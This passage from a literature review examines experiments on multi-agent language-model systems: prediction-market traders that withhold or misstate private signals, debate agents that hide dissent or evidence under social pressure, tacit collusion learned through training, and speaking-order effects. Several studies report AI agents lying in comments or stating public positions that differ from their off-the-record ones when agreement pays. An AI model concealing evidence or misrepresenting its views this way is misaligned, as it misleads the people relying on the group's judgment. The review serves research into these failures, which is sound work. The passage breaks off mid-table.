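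The third, more direct measure used an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort the comments into those that truthfully revealed the trader's signal, those that did not reveal it and those that stated the opposite. Statistical models then estimated which factors made a comment more likely to fall into a more deceptive category, with lying as the most deceptive. The judge assessed each round separately, so a trader that had already disclosed its signal and didn't repeat it could have counted as withholding.

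Traders concealed more in the harder markets. The odds of a more deceptive comment were nearly four times as high in Very Hard markets as in Easy ones, although a plain statement would have been especially useful there. Their trades may still have revealed the information they withheld in comments. The more capable teams kept close to the honest prices in Easy and Medium markets, so others could infer their signals from the price.

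Traders told to ignore future rounds were no more open than those told to think ahead, although they should have been if traders concealed their signals to profit later. The instruction to think ahead changed the odds of a more deceptive comment by about 1%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and had no significant effect on accuracy. The experiment could have detected a large change in average error but not a small one.

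Market length provides another test. A trader on its first turn has two more turns to profit from a secret in a nine-round market, but none in a three-round market. Comments in comparable rounds were about equally deceptive in both markets.

A change in wording had a much larger effect. In a second wave of 1,728 markets, Galanis told traders which positions and models had earned the most in the earlier markets, and that public comments had not affected accuracy. The scoring rule was the same, but the odds of a more deceptive comment more than doubled. The comparison is not a randomised experiment because this wave came later, although the model versions were identical. Reading about profits and rivals may have made the traders more secretive, or they may have concluded that honest comments were useless.

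### Whether the traders planned ahead

Galanis also examined how openness changed from round to round. The table shows the odds of a more deceptive comment, relative to round 1 of a market of the same length. Lower numbers mean more openness. An asterisk marks a trader's last turn.

| Round | Trader | 3-round markets | 6-round markets | 9-round markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00* | 1.00 | 1.00 |
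| 2 | 2 | 0.65* | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.53* | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1 | | 0.76* | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2 | | 0.87* | 0.85 |
| 6 | 3 | | 0.60* | 0.54 |
| 7 | 1 | | | 0.83* |
| 8 | 2 | | | 0.94* |
| 9 | 3 | | | 0.62* |

Disclosure rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which were the final rounds of the three kinds of market. Galanis concludes that the traders had some sense that secrecy was to their advantage but could not plan over several rounds, and instead treated every third round as a possible ending. A trader that planned to keep its signal secret until it no longer had any value would withhold it in round 6 of a nine-round market and be willing to disclose it on its own last turn. But traders were open in round 6 even when three rounds remained, and traders 1 and 2 showed little or no increase in openness on their last turns.

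The first part of this conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The traders concealed about as much when secrecy could not benefit them, so they may simply have been discreet, as human traders often are. The explanation based on round numbers is also doubtful. Each prompt stated how many rounds the market had, so a trader had no obvious reason to think that a nine-round market might end in round 6.

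Trader 3 always acted in rounds 3, 6 and 9, and Galanis acknowledges that the data can't fully separate the two explanations. In nine-round markets, trader 3 was the most open trader from the start and became no more open later, so the rise may reflect who was speaking rather than when. Trader 3 acts after the other two, when the answer is often clear, and may mention its signal just to explain its trade.

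The last-turn test is also limited because disclosing a signal in a comment on the last turn doesn't change a trader's payoff, so even a trader that had planned perfectly might stay silent. The comparison between markets of different lengths avoids this problem, and it also shows no sign that traders concealed more when they could profit from it on later turns. The evidence therefore still supports Galanis's main conclusion that these models concealed information without planning ahead.

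### Whether newer models do better

The April models were more accurate in the first three levels, but this is weak evidence about whether they planned, because traders that hold back at first can still reach an accurate final price. Galanis analysed comments only from the January models, so it is unknown whether the April models withheld evidence, lied or timed their disclosures.

Even the gain in accuracy is less informative than it looks. The April models were right in every Medium market, but in those markets trader 3 holds the "no" that settles the question and also makes the final trade, so it doesn't need to infer anything from the others. In Hard markets, where trader 3 has to infer two signals, only 51% of markets were correct, and almost one in five was confidently wrong.

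In the Very Hard markets, 66% of the April prices ended near 50%, up from 38% in January. Three honest traders would leave the price there if none of them learned from the others' trades. Bluffing would more likely have pushed the price away from 50%, so a failure to learn from trades explains the result better. Withholding information in comments could also have contributed, because one truthful comment could have settled the question. Requiring some teams to publish their signals would show how much of the error came from secrecy and how much from poor reasoning.

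Galanis cites studies from 2023 and 2024 to support the claim that language models cannot plan. Those studies are weak evidence about the April models, and the experiment does not show whether a more capable model would wait when waiting would raise its payoff.

### Delays that agents do not choose

Agents can also respond late because of a slow connection. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Each agent could switch between cooperating and defecting every second, and a switch took effect after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5. In the prompt, the researchers told agents about the delay and instructed them to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest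 exploiting the delay.

With both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues argue that slow retaliation makes defection more tempting, while very long delays also interrupt the cycle of defection and retaliation. A simple simulation of these two effects produced the same pattern.

Their evidence that agents knowingly exploited the delay is weaker. In the example they quote, an agent noted that its partner had not retaliated, "which indicates patience", and then defected. It seems to have mistaken the delay for patience. The recovery at long delays may also come from the set-up. Agents saw only the last 15 seconds of history, so with a 20-second delay, the defection that provoked a retaliation was out of view by the time the retaliation arrived. Each condition had only ten trials, and the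 prompt always gave agents the same agreeable but anxious personality.

The game has no shared question, so it doesn't measure how delay affects pooled judgments. But a panel could make a similar mistake if its members took a late objection for agreement.

### Agents trained for profit

An agent that doesn't plan when a prompt tells it to might still learn to hold back if training rewards it for doing so. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models for profit using reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely when it earns more. In one of their markets, traders privately learn what an asset is worth and place orders. The price moves with the sum of these orders and some random ones, so larger orders reveal more of what the traders know. If two traders place orders about a quarter smaller than they would in competition, each earns 12.5%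 more.

One model learned to restrain its orders in this way and earned about 15% more than competitive traders would. To find out whether the restraint was strategic, Tran and Yu copied a running market and forced one trader in the copy to order more aggressively. The other trader did not react. The model also placed the same orders when it traded alone, and learned the same rule when training gave it no credit for later profits. It had learned to order exactly the value stated in its prompt, a fixed rule that happened to be profitable in that market.

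In a second market, where two firms set prices, what the model learned depended on the opponent it trained against. A model trained against copies of itself learned a fixed markup. Against an opponent that kept undercutting it, the model learned to match the cuts, but only if training gave each action credit for later profits. It never learned the price war that would have deterred the opponent, because it rarely tried one. Training for profit might likewise fail to teach an agent to delay if the agent rarely tries waiting, or if the reward comes too late for training to credit it to the wait.

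These markets don't test whether agents withhold evidence from a group, because all the informed traders know the same value. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) combines different private signals, and its agents learn from past payouts how much to bet on their predictions. But each agent's prediction and bet depend only on the question and its own signal, so an agent cannot gain by waiting to see what others do.

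No published experiment appears to have used reinforcement learning to train agents that hold different evidence about an uncertain question, are rewarded individually and choose when to disclose their evidence. The closest is the number-sorting task of Jha and colleagues, which showed that training can produce withholding when withholding leads to higher reward, although the agents had no uncertain question to judge.

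Tran and Yu's copying method could also test for strategic delay in a prediction market. An experimenter could copy the market just before a trader acts and change only whether that trader will have another turn. If the trader disclosed less when it had another turn coming, the prospect of that turn would be the cause.

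## Debate experiments in which agents hold back dissent, evidence or effort

In most AI debates, agents gain nothing by outdoing one another. An agent can still agree in public with an answer it rejects in private, leave out evidence that only it has, or rely on the others' work. The traders in Galanis's study concealed about as much when they could not benefit from secrecy as when they could, so agents may hold back even without a payoff.

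### Private and public answers

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, looked for hidden disagreement by asking every question twice. In each round of a discussion, an agent gave an answer that the other agents could see. In a separate call, the same model received the same information and gave a private answer, after being told that nobody else would see it.

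They describe the results with three rates. The withholding rate, c, is how often agents publicly state the majority's answer when their last private answer disagreed with the majority of the answers they can see. The internalisation rate, a, is how often their new private answer then matches the majority's as well. The net correction rate, γ, is the rate at which agents that see others disagree with them move from a wrong answer to the right one, minus the rate at which they move from the right answer to a wrong one.

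Suppose B's private answer about the code is "unsafe" after the first round, while A and C have both said "safe". If B says "safe" in the second round, Mansuri and colleagues count this as withholding. If B's private answer in that round is also "safe", they also count it as internalisation.

### When a correct minority can grow

Mansuri and colleagues used these rates to work out whether a few agents with the right answer can win over a large group. In their model, each agent sees the latest statements of several others. If most of them disagree with it, the agent states the majority's answer with probability c, and then adopts that answer privately with probability a. Otherwise it states its own answer and may then reconsider it, with a probability that rises with the amount of disagreement it sees.

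In an example group of 1,000 agents, only ten privately have the right answer, and a is 0.5. An agent that states its own answer and finds that everyone else disagrees always reconsiders. It ends up with the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, so the net correction rate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

If c is 0.3, three of the ten agents state the majority's answer, and on average 1.5 of them adopt it. The other seven state the right answer, but 1.4 of them reconsider and switch to the wrong one. The seven correct statements are 0.7% of what the rest of the group sees, so about seven agents with the wrong answer reconsider, and about 5.6 of those switch to the right one. The minority grows from 10 to about 12.7. If c is 0.8, it shrinks to about 7.2 by the same steps.

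On average, each correct agent that speaks up adds γ correct agents, and each one that goes along with the majority removes a. The minority therefore grows if

(1 − c)γ > ca, which is the same as c < c* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, the critical rate c* is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55.

If agents never adopted the answers they repeated, a would be zero and c* would be 1, so the right answer would spread as long as its supporters sometimes stated it. If reconsidering did more harm than good, γ would be negative and the minority would shrink no matter how often its members stated their answer. Above c*, a group can still reach the right answer if enough agents start with it. The threshold also requires each agent to see at least three others. An agent that sees only one other treats that agent's statement as the majority, so a lone correct answer can always spread.

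### A hiring panel with divided clues

To test the theory, Mansuri and colleagues used a hidden profile, a kind of task psychologists introduced in 1985. In these tasks, the information everyone shares points to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining what its members know separately. Five agents had to choose the stronger of two job candidates, the one with more positive findings in the reference checks. All five received a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger.

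Most agents also had private notes with two findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they saw the weaker candidate ahead four to three. In some tasks, up to three agents had better notes and saw the stronger candidate ahead five to four. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could disclose one note. An agent that saw the weaker candidate ahead needed only two more findings for the stronger one to reverse the count.

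Mansuri and colleagues ran 120 of these tasks with each of nine models under three sets of instructions. The honesty instruction told agents that a lone correct dissent was worth more to the team than agreement. The neutral version added nothing. The cohesion instruction told agents to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and told them "you are evaluated on team cohesion as well as on correctness".

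Agents went along with the majority more often as the pressure to conform increased. Mansuri and colleagues also found that the majority's accuracy improved less over the discussion as c rose relative to c*, as the theory predicts. The cohesion instruction penalises dissent, however, so an agent that gives in under it may be doing what the prompt rewards. Only the honesty and neutral versions test whether agents conform when nothing in the prompt favours it.

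Models that reason before answering went along with the majority less often than the others, but still more often than their own c* under every instruction. When they went along, their private answers usually changed too, so a was high and c* was low. Mansuri and colleagues reran six of these models with reasoning switched off or, in one case, reduced to the lowest setting. All six gained more from discussion than before. Switching off reasoning changes much else about a model, so this doesn't show that lower internalisation caused the improvement.

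### Setting the rate from outside

Conformity and small gains could occur together without one causing the other, so Mansuri and colleagues controlled c directly in four models. In one version, the program replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, so no agent could publicly join a majority it privately opposed. In another, it replaced each public answer with the majority's, so every agent conformed.

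Forcing agents to conform almost eliminated the gain. The design partly guarantees this result, because the team's score depends on its public answers, and copying the last round's majority tends to keep that majority in place. Publishing the private answers, a more informative test, raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. In the other three models, public and private answers already matched, so there was little hidden disagreement to reveal.

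The gap between c and c* ranked the settings well, even when Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates from half the tasks and measured the gain on the other half. But teams that started with a wrong majority reached the right answer more often than the model predicted, and they did so when private clues reached the whole team. The model tracks only answers, so it doesn't account for evidence.

The data also give only limited support to the idea that visible dissent makes agents reconsider. In a check that shuffled the amount of disagreement agents faced, reconsideration grew in proportion to disagreement in only a minority of settings. In addition, c* describes a tiny minority in a very large group, while these teams had five members and debated for three rounds. c* is therefore safer to use as a rough guide to which teams will benefit from discussion than as a sharp boundary.

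### Other tasks

Mansuri and colleagues repeated the test on three existing benchmarks. One of them, HiddenBench, is a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) created in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. MedEInst tasks require a medical diagnosis that depends on one crucial clue, which Mansuri and colleagues gave to at most three of five agents. MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, each of which they gave to a different agent.

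The gain from discussion fell as c rose relative to c* on HiddenBench and MedEInst, but the relation was unclear on MuSiQue. Agents on MuSiQue switched from right answers to wrong ones more readily than the reverse, so the estimated c* was zero and the model predicted no recovery, but teams still improved a little. Mansuri and colleagues point out that wrong free-text answers rarely match, so they seldom form a majority, and that disclosed documents stay visible to everyone.

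Agents went along with the majority least often on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option, and most often on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral. The rational agents in cascade models also defer when their own evidence is weak, so some of the conformity that c measures may be justified.

### Whether agents hide their answers or change them

An agent withholds dissent only if it still disagrees. Mansuri and colleagues' withholding rate is broader, because it counts every case in which an agent publicly joins a majority that its previous private answer opposed, even if new evidence has since persuaded it. When they sorted these cases, they found that the reasoning models' private answers had mostly moved to the majority's side too, and that the evidence visible to those models mostly favoured that side. Public agreement despite private disagreement appeared mainly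 in GPT-4o-mini and under the cohesion instruction, and the other cases are better described as conceding than withholding.

"Internalisation" is also too strong a word for these measurements, because it implies that an agent comes to accept what it has said. The public and private answers came from separate calls in the same round, and the private call did not include the public answer, so a match between them shows only that both had moved to the majority's side.

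Some changes of answer may have nothing to do with the majority. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

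Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to another copy's answer when the agent could see what the others had said. These 960 changes were 349 from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Mansuri and colleagues did not test agents reconsidering alone, so their rates may include changes that agents would have made anyway.

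Hao and colleagues also showed agents sets of four peer answers, controlling how many were right. Accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. A single correct answer among three wrong ones had little effect. A correct minority faces the same difficulty in Mansuri and colleagues' model.

The clearest evidence of hidden disagreement comes from an experiment that gave agents a reason to hide it. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a research paper. At each turn, both copies gave one position off the record and one in public. One copy was the target of the experiment, and in some runs its prompt described a relationship in which it would benefit from agreeing with the other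 copy or be worse off for disagreeing.

The target's public and off-the-record positions differed in 2.8% of cases without this pressure and in 39.9% with it. When the background instead strengthened the target's own position, they differed in 0.5% of cases. Under pressure, the rate ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One agent wrote off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still considered the evidence for the promotion insufficient.

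The two positions came from the same agent with the same conversation history, and they diverged much more when the agent had something to lose by disagreeing. This is good evidence that agents can hold back in response to a described payoff. The stakes were fictional, though, and a model playing a junior researcher may write what such a person would plausibly say. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't measure any loss of accuracy. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the off-the-record replies as the model's real beliefs.

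The low figure without pressure fits Mansuri and colleagues' finding that public and private answers already matched in three of four models. Agents with no incentive to agree seem to hide a settled disagreement only occasionally, and more often give the majority's answer in private too.

### Looking inside the models

A model's private answer is still a written reply to a prompt. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) instead examined models' internal activity, using questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands has to identify Spain before it can answer "Madrid". The model answered once alone and again after three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". Ni and Zou checked whether the model still represented Spain the second time.

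They did this with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in the middle of a network into words the model is disposed to produce. The score in the table covers only cases where the model adopted the majority's answer. It is how often the original intermediate step was among the lens's top 100 tokens (words or parts of words), minus the same figure for an unrelated place or institution.

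| Model | Gave in, own earlier answer visible | Score | Gave in, own earlier answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

All four models still represented the original step in at least one condition while stating the majority's answer. They did so even when they could not see their earlier answer or had never given one. The step therefore need not be left over from an earlier view, because the model can work it out again from the question. For this reason, Ni and Zou describe it as a premise the model represents, not as a belief.

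A low score doesn't show that a model has abandoned its answer. When a coordinator told the models which answer to state, the scores were also low, at 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and close to zero for the others. The models then had no need to work out an answer themselves.

Ni and Zou also tested whether the represented step could affect the answer. Adding activity associated with that step brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated step. This had no effect on the other two models. When copies of a model debated freely, a vote based on these internal readings was no more accurate after the first round of discussion than a vote based on stated answers, so a designer could not reliably improve a panel by counting the internal readings instead.

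Whether an agent can see its own earlier answer may matter more in practice. Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it raised the share of cases in which it gave in from 8% to 89%, but doing the same with Llama lowered the share from 90% to 71%.

### Evidence that never reaches the group

An agent can voice its disagreement and still leave out facts that would help the group. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to disclose notes that supported their own recommendation and withhold notes that supported the right candidate. Most agents held two notes supporting the right candidate and one supporting the weaker candidate. If they had chosen their first note to disclose at random, two-thirds of those notes would have supported the right candidate.

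Agents could disclose only one note per round, so those that chose a note supporting their recommendation may have been arguing for it rather than trying to conceal the others. Either way, the team missed evidence, and teams almost never answered correctly unless enough evidence was shared. GPT-4o-mini is weaker than the reasoning models, but its teams gathered enough evidence more often. They made less use of that evidence but still gained more from discussion overall.

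HiddenBench shows how large the loss can be. In one task, four agents must choose between evacuating to North Hill, East Town or West City. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two places have supplies or shelter. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that an upstream dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town. The river level and the coming dam release are informational complements, since neither reveals the danger to the bridge on its own.

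Across 15 models, Li and colleagues found that groups with the facts divided among their members were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The best groups, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while the same model with all the facts reached 98.1%.

Li and colleagues then tested whether agents failed to share information or failed to use it. On 18 of the tasks, they made every agent disclose all its information in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, which shows that these agents could use the information once they had it.

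The agents had no evident reason to conceal what they knew, and nobody had told them that the others had different information. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents this raised their accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Part of the problem was therefore that agents did not realise their facts were new to the others.

A more specific request worked much better. Before anyone voted, Li and colleagues asked each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and results were similar for two Gemini models. Mansuri and colleagues likewise invited agents to disclose a clue every round, and their teams gained more from discussion on HiddenBench than on MedEInst or MuSiQue.

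Asking an agent to dissent was less reliable. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the others, accuracy on the three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent that objects for the sake of it can disrupt a group that is already sharing information well.

The low accuracy on HiddenBench partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They generated most of them with GPT-4.1 and kept only those where GPT-4.1 agents with divided information were right at most 20% of the time before discussion. In ordinary debates, the shared information will often support the right answer, and missing facts will reduce accuracy less.

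People have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to human groups. Discussion raised the groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people with full information reached 60.4%. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion and reached 73.3% with full information.

In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) compared 500 human group chats with discussions among small open models on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The AI groups followed majorities more, settled on an answer earlier and were less likely to mention a card that only one member had originally chosen. Such a card may be a mistake, so leaving it out doesn't always hurt the group's answer.

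Tak and colleagues' experiment is also one of the few in which agents could choose when to speak. Each agent gave its message a priority from 1 to 5 and could choose a low one to let others go first. The average priority was close to 3, the normal level, in every kind of group. This gives little sign of widespread waiting, though some agents may have waited without moving the average much. Agents in this task also had nothing to gain by waiting.

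### Whether agents work less in a group

Free-riding is harder to detect than hidden disagreement, because an experimenter has to measure what an agent did as well as what it answered.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) argues that models "loaf" when they believe others are involved. Each model had to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered among irrelevant log entries. The prompt also contained a wrong code, presented as an unverified guess. Some prompts said that one or more AI auditors, all fictitious, would check the answer. When a prompt mentioned at least two auditors, it also said they had already agreed on the wrong code.

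Shehata and Li ran the task 22,500 times with three models, using text from three benchmarks as background. The table shows how often two of the models found the right code.

| Model and background text | No auditors | One auditor, no verdict | Two auditors, agreed on wrong code | Five auditors, agreed on wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
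| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |

The third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost never adopted the wrong code. Its accuracy stayed at 100% with two of the background texts and at about 50% with the other, regardless of the number of auditors.

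Shehata and Li count adopting the wrong code as loafing, but a model can do all the work and still defer to the auditors. With the SWE-bench text and two auditors, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong code in 74% of runs. Its responses still averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 (citing none of the three relevant facts) to 5 (citing all three). Even if every other run scored 5, the runs with the wrong code would have averaged at least 2.8. Many of them therefore cited some of the evidence and gave the auditors' answer anyway, which looks more like conformity than loafing.

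Citations are an unreliable sign of how much work an agent did. With the GAIA text and no auditors, GPT-5.4 found the right code every time but cited almost none of the facts.

The effect of group size also doesn't fit the loafing explanation well. If models worked less because they shared responsibility, accuracy should fall as the group grows. But in five of the six rows, accuracy was higher with five auditors than with two, and a single auditor made little difference in all but one row. The statement that the auditors had agreed on an answer is what lowered accuracy.

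The exception is GPT-5.4 with the Multi-Challenge text, where adding one auditor who had endorsed nothing lowered accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those runs, so copying can't explain most of the drop. It may have put in less effort or misunderstood the prompt. Comparing the length of its reasoning with and without an auditor could help distinguish these explanations.

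Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take their title from research published in 1913 on how people's individual effort falls as their team grows, but they measured the variety of answers. Up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered a question and then debated it for two rounds. Bertalanič and Fortuna then calculated the team's effective size as 2 raised to the power of the entropy of its answers, so thirty agents count as two if they split evenly between two answers and as one if they all agree.

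With debate, effective size levelled off at about 1.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on a set of mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, teams of 30 reached an effective size of about 6 when agents instead saw either their own previous answer or other agents' answers to unrelated problems, so reading each other's answers to the same problem did make agents more alike. On one of the multiple-choice sets, however, the correlation between answers was already about 0.97 before debate.

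These results show that the agents' answers were correlated, but not that the agents reduced their effort. Thirty agents that each worked hard and solved a problem correctly would also have an effective size of one. On the mathematics problems, debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, with a net gain of about eight percentage points. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often agents were right or wrong on the same mathematics problems. By this measure, extra agents soon stopped adding independent evidence in every condition, even without debate, which suggests that copies of one model share many errors from the start.

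The "lazy agents" in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* are a closer example of reduced effort, because the paper examines what each agent contributed and not just whether their answers matched. It found that when a planning agent and a reasoning agent were trained together on a shared reward, one could come to dominate while the other contributed little. But the paper traces this to the loss function, so it doesn't show that the lazy agent was saving itself work, as a free-rider in an economic model does. The two agents were also building one solution together instead of judging the same question separately.

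No experiment here establishes how often members of a voting panel stop checking because others will do it. Removing an agent and finding that accuracy stays the same would not show that the agent had stopped checking, because removing a diligent agent that reaches the same conclusions as the others would have the same result. A record of tool use would be more informative, because it would show whether C opened the code before voting "safe", even if the vote was right.

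## Simultaneous and sequential protocols compared

The most direct way to judge a protocol is to keep the agents and questions the same, change only the order or visibility of the answers, and compare the group's accuracy. Few experiments do exactly this, but several come close by changing who speaks first, comparing votes taken before and after a discussion, or hiding a running total from some groups.

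### Putting the strongest agent first or last

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested teams made of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. It used ten pairings, such as GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, and gave each team 798 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The agents spoke one after another for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the majority answer in the fourth round became the team's answer. In one version the stronger model spoke first in every round, and in the other it spoke last.

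| | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Team, strong agent last | Team, strong agent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.29% | 62.32% | 66.43% | 68.78% |
| Strong agent's influence | | | 58.83% | 79.84% |

Xu and colleagues measured influence on the questions where the two models gave different answers when asked alone and the debate ended on one of those two answers. These were about 45% of all questions. Influence is the share of these questions on which the debate ended on the strong model's answer.

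Moving the strong agent from last to first raised its influence by 21 percentage points but raised the team's accuracy by only 2.3 points. Accuracy rose on all four sets of questions, too consistently to attribute to chance.

A rough calculation suggests why the loss in accuracy was so small. A shift of 21 points on 45% of the questions changes whose answer wins on about 9.5% of all questions. The strong agent was far more accurate than the weak one where they disagreed, so losing a random selection of these disputes would have lowered the team's accuracy by about four points. The actual drop was little more than half that. The strong agent therefore seems to have deferred more often when its own answer was wrong, which means that it gained useful information from hearing the weak agent first.

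An agent that waits gains information but loses influence. By the time the last agent speaks, two others have already committed to answers and may have formed a majority. In the running example, B already has proof of the flaw, so it would lose influence and learn little by waiting.

The loss of influence was greatest when the models were close in ability. The strong model gained about 0.4 points less influence from going first for every extra percentage point by which it outscored the weak one. Xu and colleagues found no such pattern for accuracy.

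Part of the last speaker's disadvantage comes from its tendency to agree. When Xu and colleagues prompted the strong agent in last place to be less agreeable, its influence rose to 68.38% and the team's accuracy rose to 68.08%. This recovered about 70% of the accuracy the team had lost by putting the strong agent last. Prompting it to be more agreeable cut the team's accuracy to about 61.3%, slightly below the strong model's accuracy alone.

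Giving the strong agent more influence did not always improve accuracy. When the weak agents were also prompted to be agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose further, to 71.43%, but accuracy fell to 67.23%. The weak agents evidently had something to contribute, and the team lost some of it when they deferred too easily.

Xu and colleagues did not test a simultaneous protocol. A closed vote would have worked badly for these teams because the two weak agents were copies of one model, set to give its most probable reply. They would nearly always have voted alike and outvoted the strong agent, so the team would have been right only about 41% of the time. A debate with simultaneous rounds might have done as well as either speaking order.

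Both orders beat the strong model alone, but this does not prove that the other agents helped it. In a debate, the strong model answers four times and can correct itself, and Hao and colleagues found that agents often change disputed answers when they reconsider alone. Letting the strong model answer four times without the others would separate the effect of reconsidering from the effect of the other agents.

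### Order when the first answers are independent

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested the effect of speaking order in a panel whose members all gave their first verdicts independently. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. In the second round they read each other's arguments and could change their verdicts. Ji ran all six possible orders on 1,950 examples from six datasets.

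The gap between the best and worst order ranged from 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points on five datasets and was 8.0 points on the sixth, which contained scientific claims. Some of this may be chance, since running the same order six times would also give slightly different results. On one dataset of 250 examples, the 2.0-point gap amounts to five examples.

The first speaker tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured. Panels rejected more claims when the skeptic spoke first and accepted more when the advocate did. This influence makes a panel more accurate if it would otherwise have erred in the opposite direction, and less accurate if not, so no order is best for every set of questions.

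Ji also tested visibility on claims from Wikipedia. Agents that could read the full history of the previous round were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when the history was hidden. This 4.8-point gain is larger than the 4.0-point gap between speaking orders on the same claims. All three agents had the same evidence from the start, so the benefit must have come from agents pointing out details or inferences that others had missed.

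A first speaker's effect can fade if the discussion is long enough. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debated four political topics in every possible speaking order. A separate model rated each agent's attitude after each turn. On three of the topics, all the agents leaned further right in the opening statements and early rounds when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. After ten rounds, their closing attitudes were about the same in every order.

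Political attitudes have no correct value, so this experiment measures persuasion rather than accuracy. Running ten rounds might not have helped Xu and colleagues' teams. In their pilot, agreement and accuracy had largely stopped changing by the fourth round, when the strong agent was still at a disadvantage.

The order in which agents read answers has an effect separate from the order in which they write them. According to Xu and colleagues, *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* took viewpoints that agents had written independently and changed only their order in the text that agents read before updating. Viewpoints placed later had more influence. This is compatible with the advantage of speaking first, which arises because an early answer shapes what the next agents write. A simultaneous protocol removes that advantage, but the program still has to list the answers in some order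 before the next round, and the last one may carry extra weight.

### Voting with and without discussion

When agents answer independently in the first round, researchers can compare a vote on those answers with a vote after the debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* makes this comparison for ten teams of three, built from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents in each team gave their first answers and then debated for two rounds. The questions tested common sense (CommonsenseQA), academic knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

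| Questions | Teams more accurate after debate | Teams less accurate after debate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
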